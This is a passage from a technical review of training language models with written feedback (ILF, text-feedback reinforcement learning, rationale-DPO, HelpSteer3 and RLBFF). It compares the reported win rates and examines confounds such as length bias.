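A rewrite no better than the draft would win 50 percent of the time. Asking for an improvement without giving a critique added 9.4 points, giving the critique added another 4.5, and choosing the best of five rewrites added 5.2. The choice also relies on the critique, so at most about half of the total gain came from what the rater wrote. The 4.5-point gain is only about 1.5 standard errors, assuming the two win rates are independent.

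The effect is clearer in the right-hand column, where the model addressed the rater's main point 19 percentage points more often when it had the critique. But raters liked the result only slightly more. Perhaps many of the shortcomings they named mattered little to them, or the model fixed one problem but made something else worse.

Length complicates even this result. About 77 percent of the critiques concerned coverage, or something the summary had left out, and only 16 percent concerned accuracy. A longer summary is more likely to include the missing material, whether or not the model has read the critique. The drafts averaged 29 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the raters' own summaries averaged 41. When the researchers tested ways of choosing among the five refinements, the longest one beat a random one 65 percent of the time, and the one that best followed the critique did so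 56 percent of the time. Length, the spurious feature in the earlier summaries example, thus predicted raters' preferences better than following the critique did. A separation test would use critiques that call for a shorter summary, or for a correction that leaves the length unchanged.

It is unknown how much of the critiques' benefit remained after fine-tuning, because the study did not include a model trained on refinements written without critiques. Training on refinements scored only 4 points higher than training on drafts, and some of that gain must come from improvements the model could make without help.

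The researchers also tried keeping the critique in the training data, by training GPT-3 to write a critique of a draft and then the refinement. They hoped that stating the problem first would help, but the win rate fell from 36.0 to 26.1 percent. They suspect that learning both tasks was too hard with so little data.

### Why the authors' own critiques worked better

In the 2022 study, a model fine-tuned using only 100 critiques wrote summaries that beat human ones 51 percent of the time. In the 2023 study, 100 critiques gave a win rate of only 19.6 percent, no better than training on the drafts.

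Much of this drop comes from comparing against better human summaries. The first study used summaries Reddit users had written for their own posts, and the 2023 raters' summaries beat those 72 percent of the time. But critiques also improved the refinements more in the first study. Refinements written without critiques were no better than the drafts, beating them 50.3 percent of the time, while those written with critiques beat them 60.5 percent of the time. After selection, refinements written with a critique took up at least one of its points 72 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for refinements written without it.

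The authors had written those critiques themselves, under instructions to say how to improve the summary. Such a critique often describes the ideal text, so the refining model only has to follow the description. The hired raters could write whatever they liked about the summary's main shortcoming. "It misses the point of the post" is a fair criticism, but the model still has to work out what the point was.

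In 2022, the researchers picked the refinement closest in meaning to the critique, as measured by a standard text-similarity score. This method works when the critique reads like the desired summary, but on the raters' critiques it did no better than choosing at random.

The studies also used different prompts and settings, and in the first study the authors judged the summaries themselves, on only 100 test posts. So the critiques are a likely cause of the difference, but not the only one. The more useful kind of advice is also harder to give, because the rater has to work out what a good answer would contain and by then has almost written one.

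### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. During training, their model answered a prompt, read a critique and answered again. They then tested it on its first answers, without critiques. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts mostly taught the model to revise well and did little to improve its first answers, so they tried two additions.

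Self-distillation trains the model to give the revised answer straight away. If y′ is a revision written with the help of a critique, each update to the model moves in the direction

$$\big(R(x,y') - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x),$$

where R is the revision's reward and b is the average reward of the model's first attempts at the same prompt. A revision that scores above b becomes more likely as a first answer, and one that scores below it becomes less likely.

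The choice of the baseline b matters. Suppose two of eight first attempts at a puzzle are right, and all eight are right after being revised using critiques. If b is the average score of the revisions, each revision scores zero and the model learns nothing. Using the first attempts' average of 0.25 instead gives each revision a score of 0.75. Song and colleagues describe ILF's approach as the special case that only imitates successful revisions, and it did worse in their tests.

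In feedback prediction, the model reads the prompt and its own answer and learns to predict the critique, by minimizing −log p(critique | prompt, answer) alongside the usual reward objective. Song and colleagues argue that this helps most when the model nearly always fails. A reward of zero then carries almost no information, but the model can learn from every word of a critique. A model trained this way can also criticize and revise its own answers at inference time.

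| First answers on | Before training | Rewards only | Critiques as extra context | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500, competition problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024, harder competition problems | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench, story writing (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

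*From Song and colleagues. The two mathematics rows come from models trained on the same set of problems.*

The gains are large where the test resembles the training tasks, as with the puzzles and stories, and small in mathematics. Song and colleagues also ran a control that the ILF study lacked. They replaced each critique with a sentence giving only the verdict, correct or incorrect, and kept the rest of the self-distillation procedure the same. First answers got worse on both the puzzles and MATH500, so the model learned more from the critiques than it would have from the verdicts alone.

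However, these critiques were all written by a language model, Qwen3-235B, rather than by people. It has 235 billion parameters, while the Llama model being trained has 8 billion, so some of the gain may come from transferring the larger model's skill at puzzles to the smaller one. The experiment shows that training can use the content of good critiques, but not that raters with three minutes per item would write good enough ones. Song and colleagues expect real-world feedback to be noisy or subjective enough to need filtering.

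### Corrections that users write unprompted

Chatbot users criticize chatbots without being asked, which takes no rater time. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) examined 223 conversations from a public collection and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them.

| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or reworded the request | 37 |
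| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and said what was wrong or how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error and said no more | 13 |
| Praised the answer | 9 |

Fewer than a fifth of these cases are full critiques, though users who reword a request also hint at what was missing. The researchers then had a language model search the whole collection, and it marked 173,859 examples. In the hand-labeled conversations, only 43 percent of the cases it marked were correct, and it found 58 percent of the real ones.

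For their main training test, they used only the praised answers. A human judge preferred the resulting models to the originals in 69 to 82 percent of cases, but the originals had no chat training, so almost any decent set of chat answers might have helped. Praise is also a risky signal, because Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users often praised a model for going along with inappropriate requests.

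Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of complaints is useful. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticized answers using the complaints, and compared these rewrites with answers it wrote from scratch. A reward model that wasn't shown the complaint preferred the rewrite in only 19 percent of pairs, while one that was shown it preferred the rewrite in 48 percent. Fine-tuning on the rewrites helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. The comparison may understate the value of the complaints, because the model that used them also saw the old, weak answer and may have stayed too close to it.

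Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, gave the model the old answer either with or without the user's complaint. They first removed complaints that reflected one user's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan when the original question hadn't mentioned it. This left about half of the complaints. On 1,000 of the remaining cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89 percent of the time with the complaint and 70 percent without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. Another model scored the results, and on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with human checkers (0.24, where 0 is chance), so the exact figures are uncertain.

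They then took the cases where only the version written with the complaint had solved the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. It chose the corrected version 34 percent of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's answers and 54 percent for Qwen's. Further tests suggested that this happens because models tend to misjudge the same errors they can't fix unaided, and because changes of style sway them. A model acting as judge may therefore reject the corrections that required human feedback. This could partly explain the results of Liu and colleagues. ILF is less exposed to this problem because its scoring prompt includes the critique.

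It is also possible to learn from users' replies without sorting them first. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had a model go back over its original answer y after reading the user's next message o. For each token they computed

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

which is positive if the token looks better in hindsight and negative if it looks worse. Training then makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The "yes" survives, but the words after it become less likely. A complaint can thus correct part of an answer, where a comparison would only mark the whole answer as worse.

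Training on 14,000 real conversations gave modest gains. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of instruction following. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

The approach relies on the model being a good teacher once it has read the feedback, and even that may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that training a model to match the version of itself that has read the feedback can leave it with a suboptimal policy, even when that version earns more reward. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses another weakness, that the teacher stops being useful as the student improves. Like ILF, it uses expectation-maximization, but it also trains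 the teacher to make better use of each critique.

### How fully models act on good feedback

All of these methods lose any part of a critique that the model fails to use. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss under favorable conditions. A model attempted a problem, and whenever it was wrong, a second model that knew the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The two models repeated this for up to ten rounds.

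Detailed critiques helped a good deal. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, 27 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model leveled off below the score it would have reached by using all the feedback. For the strongest models tested, versions of Claude 3.7, Jiang and colleagues attributed between 63 and 100 percent of the remaining errors, depending on the task, to a failure to act on clear and accurate feedback. The 100 percent figure is for AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so it covers a handful of errors. They found no link between these failures and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions.

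Those models date from early 2025. In the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, newer models did well on an easier task. The researchers planted one error in each of 500 good answers, in four ways. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users lost its condition and would have deleted every user. The models then revised the answers with different amounts of help.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
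|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

*Share of planted errors fixed, from Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The two middle rows use a smaller sample.*

For both models, about a third of the full benefit came from learning that something was wrong, which a bare verdict could also provide. For Qwen3-8B, nearly half came from the last step, which gives the fix. Naming the problem without giving the fix added 3 points for Gemini and 6 for Qwen, and this is the part of the feedback closest to a reason.

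## Explanations attached to preference pairs: rationale-enriched DPO

ILF trains a model on rewritten answers and leaves out the critiques behind them. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) kept the reasons in the training data by supplementing ordinary preference pairs with short explanations of why the winner won. In their method, rationale-DPO (RDPO), the model learns to prefer the winner, as in DPO, and also to write the explanation.

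A language model, usually the one about to be trained, wrote the explanations instead of the raters. It was given the prompt, both answers and the label showing which answer was preferred, and was prompted to justify that preference.

### Deriving the loss

Write e for the explanation and y_w ≻ y_l for the event that the winner beats the loser. The chain rule of probability splits the chance of seeing both the verdict and the explanation into two factors:

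$$P(y_w \succ y_l,\; e \mid x) = P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\; P(e \mid x,\; y_w \succ y_l).$$

For the first factor, Just and colleagues use DPO's formula for the probability of a preference. For the second, they ask the model to explain why y_w is better and take the probability it gives to the text e. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and they add a weight γ:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) \;-\; \gamma \log \pi(e \mid x,\; y_w \succ y_l),$$

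$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Here m is the winner's lead, and the other symbols are as in DPO. The chain rule gives γ = 1, and γ = 0 is plain DPO. Most experiments used γ = 2.

For example, a pair of summaries might come with the explanation "A is better because it is accurate." If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of A by 2 and lowered that of B by 3, A's lead over B is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the preference term is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. If the explanation has eight tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, its log-probability is −5.55.

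| γ | Preference term | Explanation term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 5.55 | 6.02 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 11.09 | 11.56 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 55.45 | 55.93 |

The gradients of the two terms differ just as widely. At this point, raising the winner's log-probability by a small amount lowers the loss by 0.038 times that amount, while the same increase for the explanation lowers it by γ times that amount. With γ = 2, the explanation's effect is about 53 times as large. (Training code that averages over the explanation's tokens would divide this ratio by the number of tokens.) If the explanation term already dominates at γ = 1, raising γ further should change little, and the experiments showed little change.

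### What connects the explanation to the answers

The formula doesn't require the two terms to agree. If one network chose the answers and another wrote the explanations, minimizing the sum would train each separately, and the first would learn exactly what it would under DPO. RDPO uses a single network for both, so an update that makes the explanation more likely also shifts the probabilities of answers, but the loss doesn't determine in which direction.

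Zaidan and Eisner's model linked reasons to judgments more tightly than RDPO does, because it treated each highlight as evidence about the classifier's own weights. Some later reward models also tie the stated reason to the score by building it into their structure. A model trained with RDPO could in principle write "because it is accurate" every time and still favor long summaries, though it would take experiments to find out whether this happens.

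### When an explanation should help, in theory

Just and colleagues also use information theory to work out when explanations should help. They reduce each explanation to the answer it supports. Let q be the true chance, given the prompt and the two answers, that the rater prefers A. Let c be the chance that the explanation supports whichever answer the rater preferred. The information that the explanation adds about the preference, in bits, then simplifies to

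$$I = H\big(cq + (1-c)(1-q)\big) - H(c),$$

where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1−a) log₂(1−a) measures how uncertain a yes-or-no event with probability a is.

| Chance that the rater prefers A | Explanation right half the time | Right 90% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.6 | 0 bits | 0.51 bits | 0.97 bits |
| 0.9 | 0 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.47 bits |

An explanation adds the most information when it is reliable and the answers alone don't make clear which one raters will prefer. The paper emphasizes cases where the answers mislead the model. Suppose a model that has learned to favor length is 90 percent sure that raters will choose the longer answer, but they choose it only 60 percent of the time. A fully reliable explanation would appear to add 0.47 bits if judged by the model's confidence, but it actually adds 0.97 bits because the raters' choices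 are less predictable than the model assumes.

A second result bounds the gap between a model's error on its training pairs and its error on new ones. The bound shrinks with more pairs and grows with the amount of detail the model has absorbed about particular prompts and answers. With explanations, two other quantities replace that detail: how much the explanations contain beyond the verdict, and how much the model still absorbs from the answers once it has the verdict and the explanation. If both are small, the model needs fewer training pairs.

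The paper assumes that the second quantity is small and justifies this only partly. This comes close to assuming that explanations keep a model away from spurious features. Both results also describe a model that reads the explanation before predicting the verdict. By this standard, "A is better" would be a perfect explanation, because it always supports the right answer, contains nothing else, and lets the model ignore the answers altogether, a problem known as label leakage. RDPO's model has to choose its answers without reading an explanation, so the theorems do little to explain why RDPO works.

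### Win rates and data savings

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback. They first fine-tuned the model on the winning answers, then applied DPO or RDPO. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers to 512 test prompts.

On Orca, DPO leveled off at a win rate of about 60 percent against the fine-tuned starting model after 9,000 pairs. RDPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66 percent. The paper bases its claim that explanations can cut the data needed by up to a factor of three on this result. On UltraFeedback, DPO, unlike RDPO, got worse as the data grew.

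In direct comparisons, RDPO models trained on as few as 1,000 pairs won more often than they lost against a DPO model trained on 11,000 or 12,000. With more data, their win rate passed 60 percent on both datasets. The reported error on these rates is under 3 points. Adding explanations to ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, produced a model that beat plain ORPO 55 to 43.

The explanations were of two kinds. A general explanation gives a high-level reason, such as that the preferred answer follows the requested format. A detailed one discusses the specifics of the two answers. With general explanations, the model reached a high win rate with fewer examples, probably because the same few qualities (clarity, directness, brevity) recur from pair to pair.

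| Model trained | General explanations | Detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60 to 63% | 60 to 66% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55 to 62% | 56 to 60% |
| Zephyr-7B | 55 to 58% | 48 to 51% |

*Win rates against DPO on Orca, from Just and colleagues. The ranges cover six values of γ from 1 to 10.*

Detailed explanations did not help Zephyr. The source of the explanations mattered less. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B gained only slightly more from their own explanations than from each other's or those of the smaller Phi-3 Mini. So the gains don't depend on learning from a stronger model, which was a worry with the machine-written critiques of Song and colleagues.

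### Shorter answers, and a judge that likes them

RDPO's clearest effect was on length.

| Dataset | Winners in training | Losers in training | DPO model's answers | RDPO model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 978 | 2,021 | 364 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 1,124 | 2,066 | 1,299 |

*Average lengths in characters, from Just and colleagues.*

In UltraFeedback, the preferred answers tend to be longer, so a model can learn length as a spurious feature. DPO's answers were far longer than the preferred ones, while RDPO's were about the same length. Both models were trained on the same pairs, so the explanations changed how the model handled length. On Orca, though, RDPO's answers were less than half as long as the preferred ones. All three general explanations printed in the paper criticize the losing answer for including unnecessary material, and the authors note that answers get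 much shorter when the explanations mention conciseness.

This makes the win rates harder to interpret, because GPT-4o judged which answer was more "helpful, harmless, and concise," so a model that had learned only to be brief would have an advantage. AlpacaEval 2.0 provides better evidence because it also reports a score corrected for length. RDPO beat DPO there too, for both Mistral and Llama 3, so brevity is unlikely to fully explain the improvement.

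The evidence on truthfulness is limited. On TriviaQA, RDPO models trained on Orca gave the exact answer 35.7 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent for DPO models. After training on UltraFeedback, the scores were 33.1 percent for RDPO and 31.5 percent for DPO. The paper doesn't give the starting model's score alongside these, so the explanations may have improved accuracy or only prevented some damage from DPO.

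When asked for an article, the RDPO model wrote about as much as the DPO model, which hints that its preference for brevity can be overridden. This is only one example, but it is how a model should behave if it treats conciseness as a reason with exceptions. Withdrawing a reason still requires retraining the model.

### Whose reasons are they?

A model that already knows which answer was preferred will produce a justification for it. The paper shows a general and a detailed explanation for one pair of answers to a question about the kidneys. The general explanation says the preferred answer simply names the organ, while the rejected one goes into excessive detail. The detailed explanation says the preferred answer explains the hormones and their roles, while the rejected one doesn't specify which hormones. The same model wrote both explanations, and they can't both be right. Yet training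 on either kind beat DPO on this dataset with this model.

These datasets contain hardly any human reasons to recover. GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind UltraFeedback. In the Orca pairs, the preferred answer comes from one of OpenAI's models and the rejected one from a smaller Llama model, so the label depends on which model wrote the answer. An explanation that praises the preferred answer's clarity may be a fair assessment, but it doesn't describe a choice anyone made.

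The explanations can still be useful. A language model can predict fairly well what people usually value, and having it write an explanation applies those predictions to the pair. In the example with the accurate and long summaries, a machine-written "because it is accurate" would favor (2, 0), and "because it is more thorough" would favor (0, 2). Either way, the model's predictions determine the weights without input from the raters. This works well when the raters want what people usually want. If they want something unusual, the model's explanation will probably give the usual motive instead.

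Just and colleagues grant that human-written explanations may be better than machine-written ones, but argue that they are expensive to collect, while a small model can write thousands without taking any rater's time. Their results support using machine-written explanations to learn more from existing comparisons.

### Shuffled and reversed explanations

As a control, the researchers shuffled the detailed explanations so that each pair got one written for another pair. The resulting model lost 99 percent of comparisons against the model trained on the original explanations. In a second control, they rewrote the general explanations to mean the opposite, and that model lost 87 percent of comparisons and won 10 percent.

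These results rule out the idea that any extra text would do. But the shuffled result is too lopsided to show how much the right explanations helped. If irrelevant explanations merely failed to help, the shuffled model should have been about as good as DPO, which wins roughly 40 percent of the time against RDPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two results together imply that plain DPO would beat the shuffled model about 98 percent of the time, so training on mismatched explanations must have badly damaged it. Training on explanations therefore strongly affects the answers through the shared weights, and bad explanations can hurt the model much more than good ones help it.

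The reversed explanations are more informative. They kept the same verdicts and still discussed the right pair, but the stated merits were reversed, and the model's answers got worse. Some part of their content therefore affected the model's behavior. It is harder to tell which part, because the paper reports only win rates. If the original explanations mostly praised brevity and the reversed ones mostly praised length, a judge told to value conciseness would produce the same result.

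It would also have been useful to shuffle the general explanations among pairs. If "it is clearer and more concise" works equally well attached to the wrong pair, the model is learning a general style preference. Similarly, the sentiment classifiers did as well with a word list as with human highlights. Training a model on text that only states which response was preferred would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra training text alone.

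### Explanations written by people

Human reasons did not do as well when researchers trained on them directly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five raters compare each pair of answers and justify their choices in their own words. These justifications averaged 483 characters, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the paper on the successor dataset, which limited raters to a sentence or two. For the 2024 paper, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B as a judge on about 6,800 pairs. One version learned to write a rater's justification and then the verdict, and another learned to give only the verdict. They tested both on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

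| RewardBench category | Verdict only | Justification, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Chat-Hard | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Reasoning | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Overall | 90.0 | 88.1 |

*Percentage of pairs judged correctly, from Wang and colleagues.*

Adding the justifications lowered the judge's overall score by about 2 points. They may have helped slightly on Chat-Hard, where telling a great general answer from a good one is closest to what the raters had been doing, and they hurt most on mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model works out why one answer is better more effectively on its own than by copying human explanations. They add that the dataset is small and the justifications are free-form, so more structured ones might work better. A conventional reward model that used the raters' strength of preference but not their justifications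 scored 92.7 on the same pairs.

This is not a direct test of RDPO. The judge writes its reasons before the verdict, so a bad reason can lead to a wrong verdict, whereas RDPO's model explains a verdict it has been given. One study also measures the accuracy of a judge, and the other measures the quality of answers. Finding out whether cheap machine explanations are good enough would require training the same model on human and machine explanations of the same pairs, which neither study did.

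Two papers from 2026 use explanations differently, grading a model's own reasoning against them. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid justification after the fact. A large language model lists the differences between two answers without knowing which one won, marks each as material or not, and draws up criteria from that list without seeing the answers. The researchers keep only the cases where the model then picks the answer the human preferred. They use these to train a smaller judge, which is rewarded only when its verdict is right, and then in proportion to how many of the material differences it found. Hiding the verdict keeps the model from working backward from it, but the reasons still come from the model rather than the rater. The instructions also treat length and formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them, so a rater who chose an answer for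 its layout has no way to record that.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) broke the human-written justifications in HelpSteer3 into checklists of separate points and rewarded a judge for making the same points in its own reasoning. Both models trained this way scored more than 7 percent higher on JudgeBench, another test of judging pairs of answers, than judges rewarded only for the right verdict. Human reasons may have helped here, after failing to help in HelpSteer2, because the judge had to find the same points as the raters without having to imitate their writing.

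## Written feedback from 7,000 raters: HelpSteer3 and the criteria drawn from it

The human-written justifications in those checklists came from HelpSteer3, a collection far larger than the 5,000 critiques behind ILF. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chip company NVIDIA had more than 7,000 raters in over 80 countries and regions write critiques of two answers to each of 40,821 prompts. The team has since trained models to write similar critiques and revise answers in response, and has broken the critiques down into yes-or-no criteria for a reward model.

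### How the raters worked

The prompts came from public logs of chatbot conversations, and 17 language models wrote the answers. Three to five raters assessed each pair of answers. For each answer, a rater wrote a critique of 50 to 250 words that began with a set phrase such as "The response is mostly helpful." Critiques were in English even when the conversation was in Korean. Raters also said which answer was better and justified that choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

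*HelpSteer3-Preference* prints the full guidelines for raters, which covered how to reason as well as how to write. Raters could not use first-person statements such as "I think that", make vague remarks, or mention the other answer. When comparing answers, they had to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and use length only to break ties. A critique written under these rules applies NVIDIA's standard to an answer and might not give the rater's own reason for liking it.

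The instructions influenced what raters wrote. NVIDIA told people rating code to check whether it had enough explanatory comments, and 38 percent of their short justifications contain words about length or detail, compared with 31 percent for general questions. The figure across all subjects is also 31 percent, which is high for a criterion meant to break ties. But the count includes words like "detailed" and "thorough", which a rater might use to say that an answer is complete.

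The critiques average 438 characters, or roughly 70 words, so most raters wrote little more than the minimum. The roughly 245,000 critiques that NVIDIA kept would still have taken more than 12,000 hours at the pace of ILF's raters, who spent about three minutes on each.

### Outlying critiques and wayward editors

For each answer, the team kept only the three critiques whose helpfulness ratings agreed most closely, and dropped the answer if those three still disagreed widely. They had read early critiques and found that when one rater called an answer slightly helpful and four others called it perfect, the one rater had usually made a mistake.

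This filtering removes many careless verdicts, but it would also remove the verdict of a rater who was the only one to notice a false date. It also makes agreement look higher than it was. *HelpSteer3-Preference* filtered the comparisons in a similar way and reports agreement of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but that figure covers only the verdicts left after the team discarded those that disagreed most.

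A separate pool of people then edited answers to follow the critiques. They skipped answers that most raters had called perfect or useless, and the finished set contains 14,461 edits. In the early rounds, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The team had these tasks redone and kept 3,274 of the bad edits as examples of what not to do. The finished set has 6,044 edits in the same subject areas, so the problem was common. The bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while the redone ones lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors left to their own judgment preferred deleting text to writing it.

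Even when their edits were acceptable, editors didn't follow every critique, and nobody had recorded which ones they followed. The researchers had a language model compare the critiques with each editor's summary of their changes, and dropped any critique that the summary didn't address. Models can also fail to act on clear feedback, as *Feedback Friction* shows.

### Models that write critiques and act on them

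In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had already trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read these critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) critiqued computer code. It was trained partly on bugs that people had inserted and described, and raters preferred its critiques to human ones more often than not, although it also reported bugs that weren't there. Both projects aimed to help people judge a model's work, whereas NVIDIA wanted to use critiques to improve the answer directly.

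The team trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to write critiques like the raters' and another to edit like the editors. When a user asks a question, a third model drafts an answer and the critic writes ten critiques of it. The system discards any that call the draft perfect and gives the editor up to three of the rest. At first the editor returned about 30 percent of drafts unchanged, even when the critiques described clear faults. Human edits leave most of the text unchanged, so a model that learns by imitating them word by word can do well by copying the draft. The team fixed this with a round of reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to prefer good edits over bad edits and unchanged copies.

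The researchers also trained an editor on the same examples with the critiques removed.

| System | AlpacaEval (easy prompts) | MT-Bench (medium) | Arena Hard (difficult) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Edited without critiques | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Edited with critiques | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |
| Edited with critiques, after reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 |

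*From Wang and colleagues. AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.*

The editor did slightly better without critiques on easy prompts, but on difficult ones, only the editors with critiques improved on the draft. Wang and colleagues conclude that critiques help when a task is hard enough to need specific advice. That is plausible, but the two middle rows are only 1.9 points apart on Arena Hard, and each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

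The evidence that critiques help is stronger when the system uses more of them. Many of the machine-written critiques only described the answer, and the team estimated that about two in each batch contained usable criticism. Raising the number of usable critiques from 2 to 16 raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. A larger version of the system, which wrote eight drafts, revised each using 16 critiques and picked the best result, scored 91.0. Picking the best of 16 unrevised drafts took about as much computation and scored 88.5.

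In a small test, human judges preferred the full system's answer 16 times and the plain draft 7 times, and called the other 21 pairs about equal. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9 percent of the time.

### Turning a paragraph into yes or no

Unlike an editor, who can use a whole paragraph of criticism, a reward model has to produce a number. In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) convert each critique into criteria that an answer either meets or fails, such as "accuracy of information". They chose yes or no over a five-point scale because raters differ over what a 3 or a 4 means. The conversion has four steps.

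1. Extraction. A language model, DeepSeek V3, reads the critique without seeing the answer. It lists the criteria that the critique applies, copies out the words that support each one, and marks the criterion as met, not met or partly met.
2. Quotation check. A program compares the copied words with the critique and rejects the criterion if they don't roughly match. In early trials without quotations, the model often invented criteria. This check removed 2.2 percent.
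3. Cleaning. The team drops "helpfulness", which turns up only because every critique has to begin with it, and the 13.8 percent of criteria marked as partly met.
4. Agreement. Another model converts each criterion into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. A criterion survives only if every other rater of that answer supplied one whose similarity to it is above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is identical.

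In the paper's example, a rater praises corrected code but would have liked a comment on line 5, where the answer had replaced "<=" with "<". The extraction turns this wish for a comment into "includes inline comments: no", with the rater's sentence as evidence.

Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted criteria against the critiques. The majority agreed with 112 of them (88.9 percent). The volunteers agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The check shows that most criteria are faithful to what the rater wrote, but it doesn't test whether the rater was right about the answer or whether the extraction missed something important.

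### How far the raters' reasons agreed

The agreement filter cut 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000, or about 33,000 if the three raters' versions of the same point are counted as one. Since there were 81,642 answers, well over half had no criteria left. These figures don't show that people who agree on a verdict hardly ever agree on the reason.

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves about 95,000 distinct criteria, and raising it to 0.9 leaves only 11,000. The raters and critiques are the same in each case, so this nearly ninefold difference comes entirely from how closely the wording has to match. For example, "correctness" and "accuracy of information" may express the same reason but still fail a strict test.

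Raters also leave things out. Someone who writes 70 words on an answer will mention only a few points, so a rater who doesn't mention clarity may still think the answer is clear. If three raters agreed about everything but each mentioned any given point only 30 percent of the time, the chance that a point mentioned by one would also be mentioned by both others would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. The filter kept about 8 percent. Real raters surely disagree sometimes, but forgetfulness and brevity alone could produce a loss this large.

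The filter may also miss some real disagreement. The published rule matches criteria by topic, with no stated requirement that the yes or no match, so one rater's "clarity: yes" might count as support for another's "clarity: no".

The team accepted the loss to avoid training on one person's idiosyncrasies, and the reward model did best at 0.8. But the decision fits poorly with the earlier paper, in which Wang and colleagues wanted three critiques of each answer because different people notice different faults. The agreement filter removes faults that only one person noticed, even though they are useful to an editor.

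### Comparing criteria with plain comparisons

To build the reward model, the team trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer a question: given this prompt and this answer, does the answer satisfy this criterion? The score is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}).$$

An answer scores 2.2 if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90 percent, and 0 if it gives "Yes" a probability of 50 percent. The team compared this method with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the raters' comparisons of the same answers.

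One of the tests, RM-Bench, comes close to a separation test for length. It pairs right answers with wrong ones. In its easy pairs the right answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and in its hard pairs the wrong one is.

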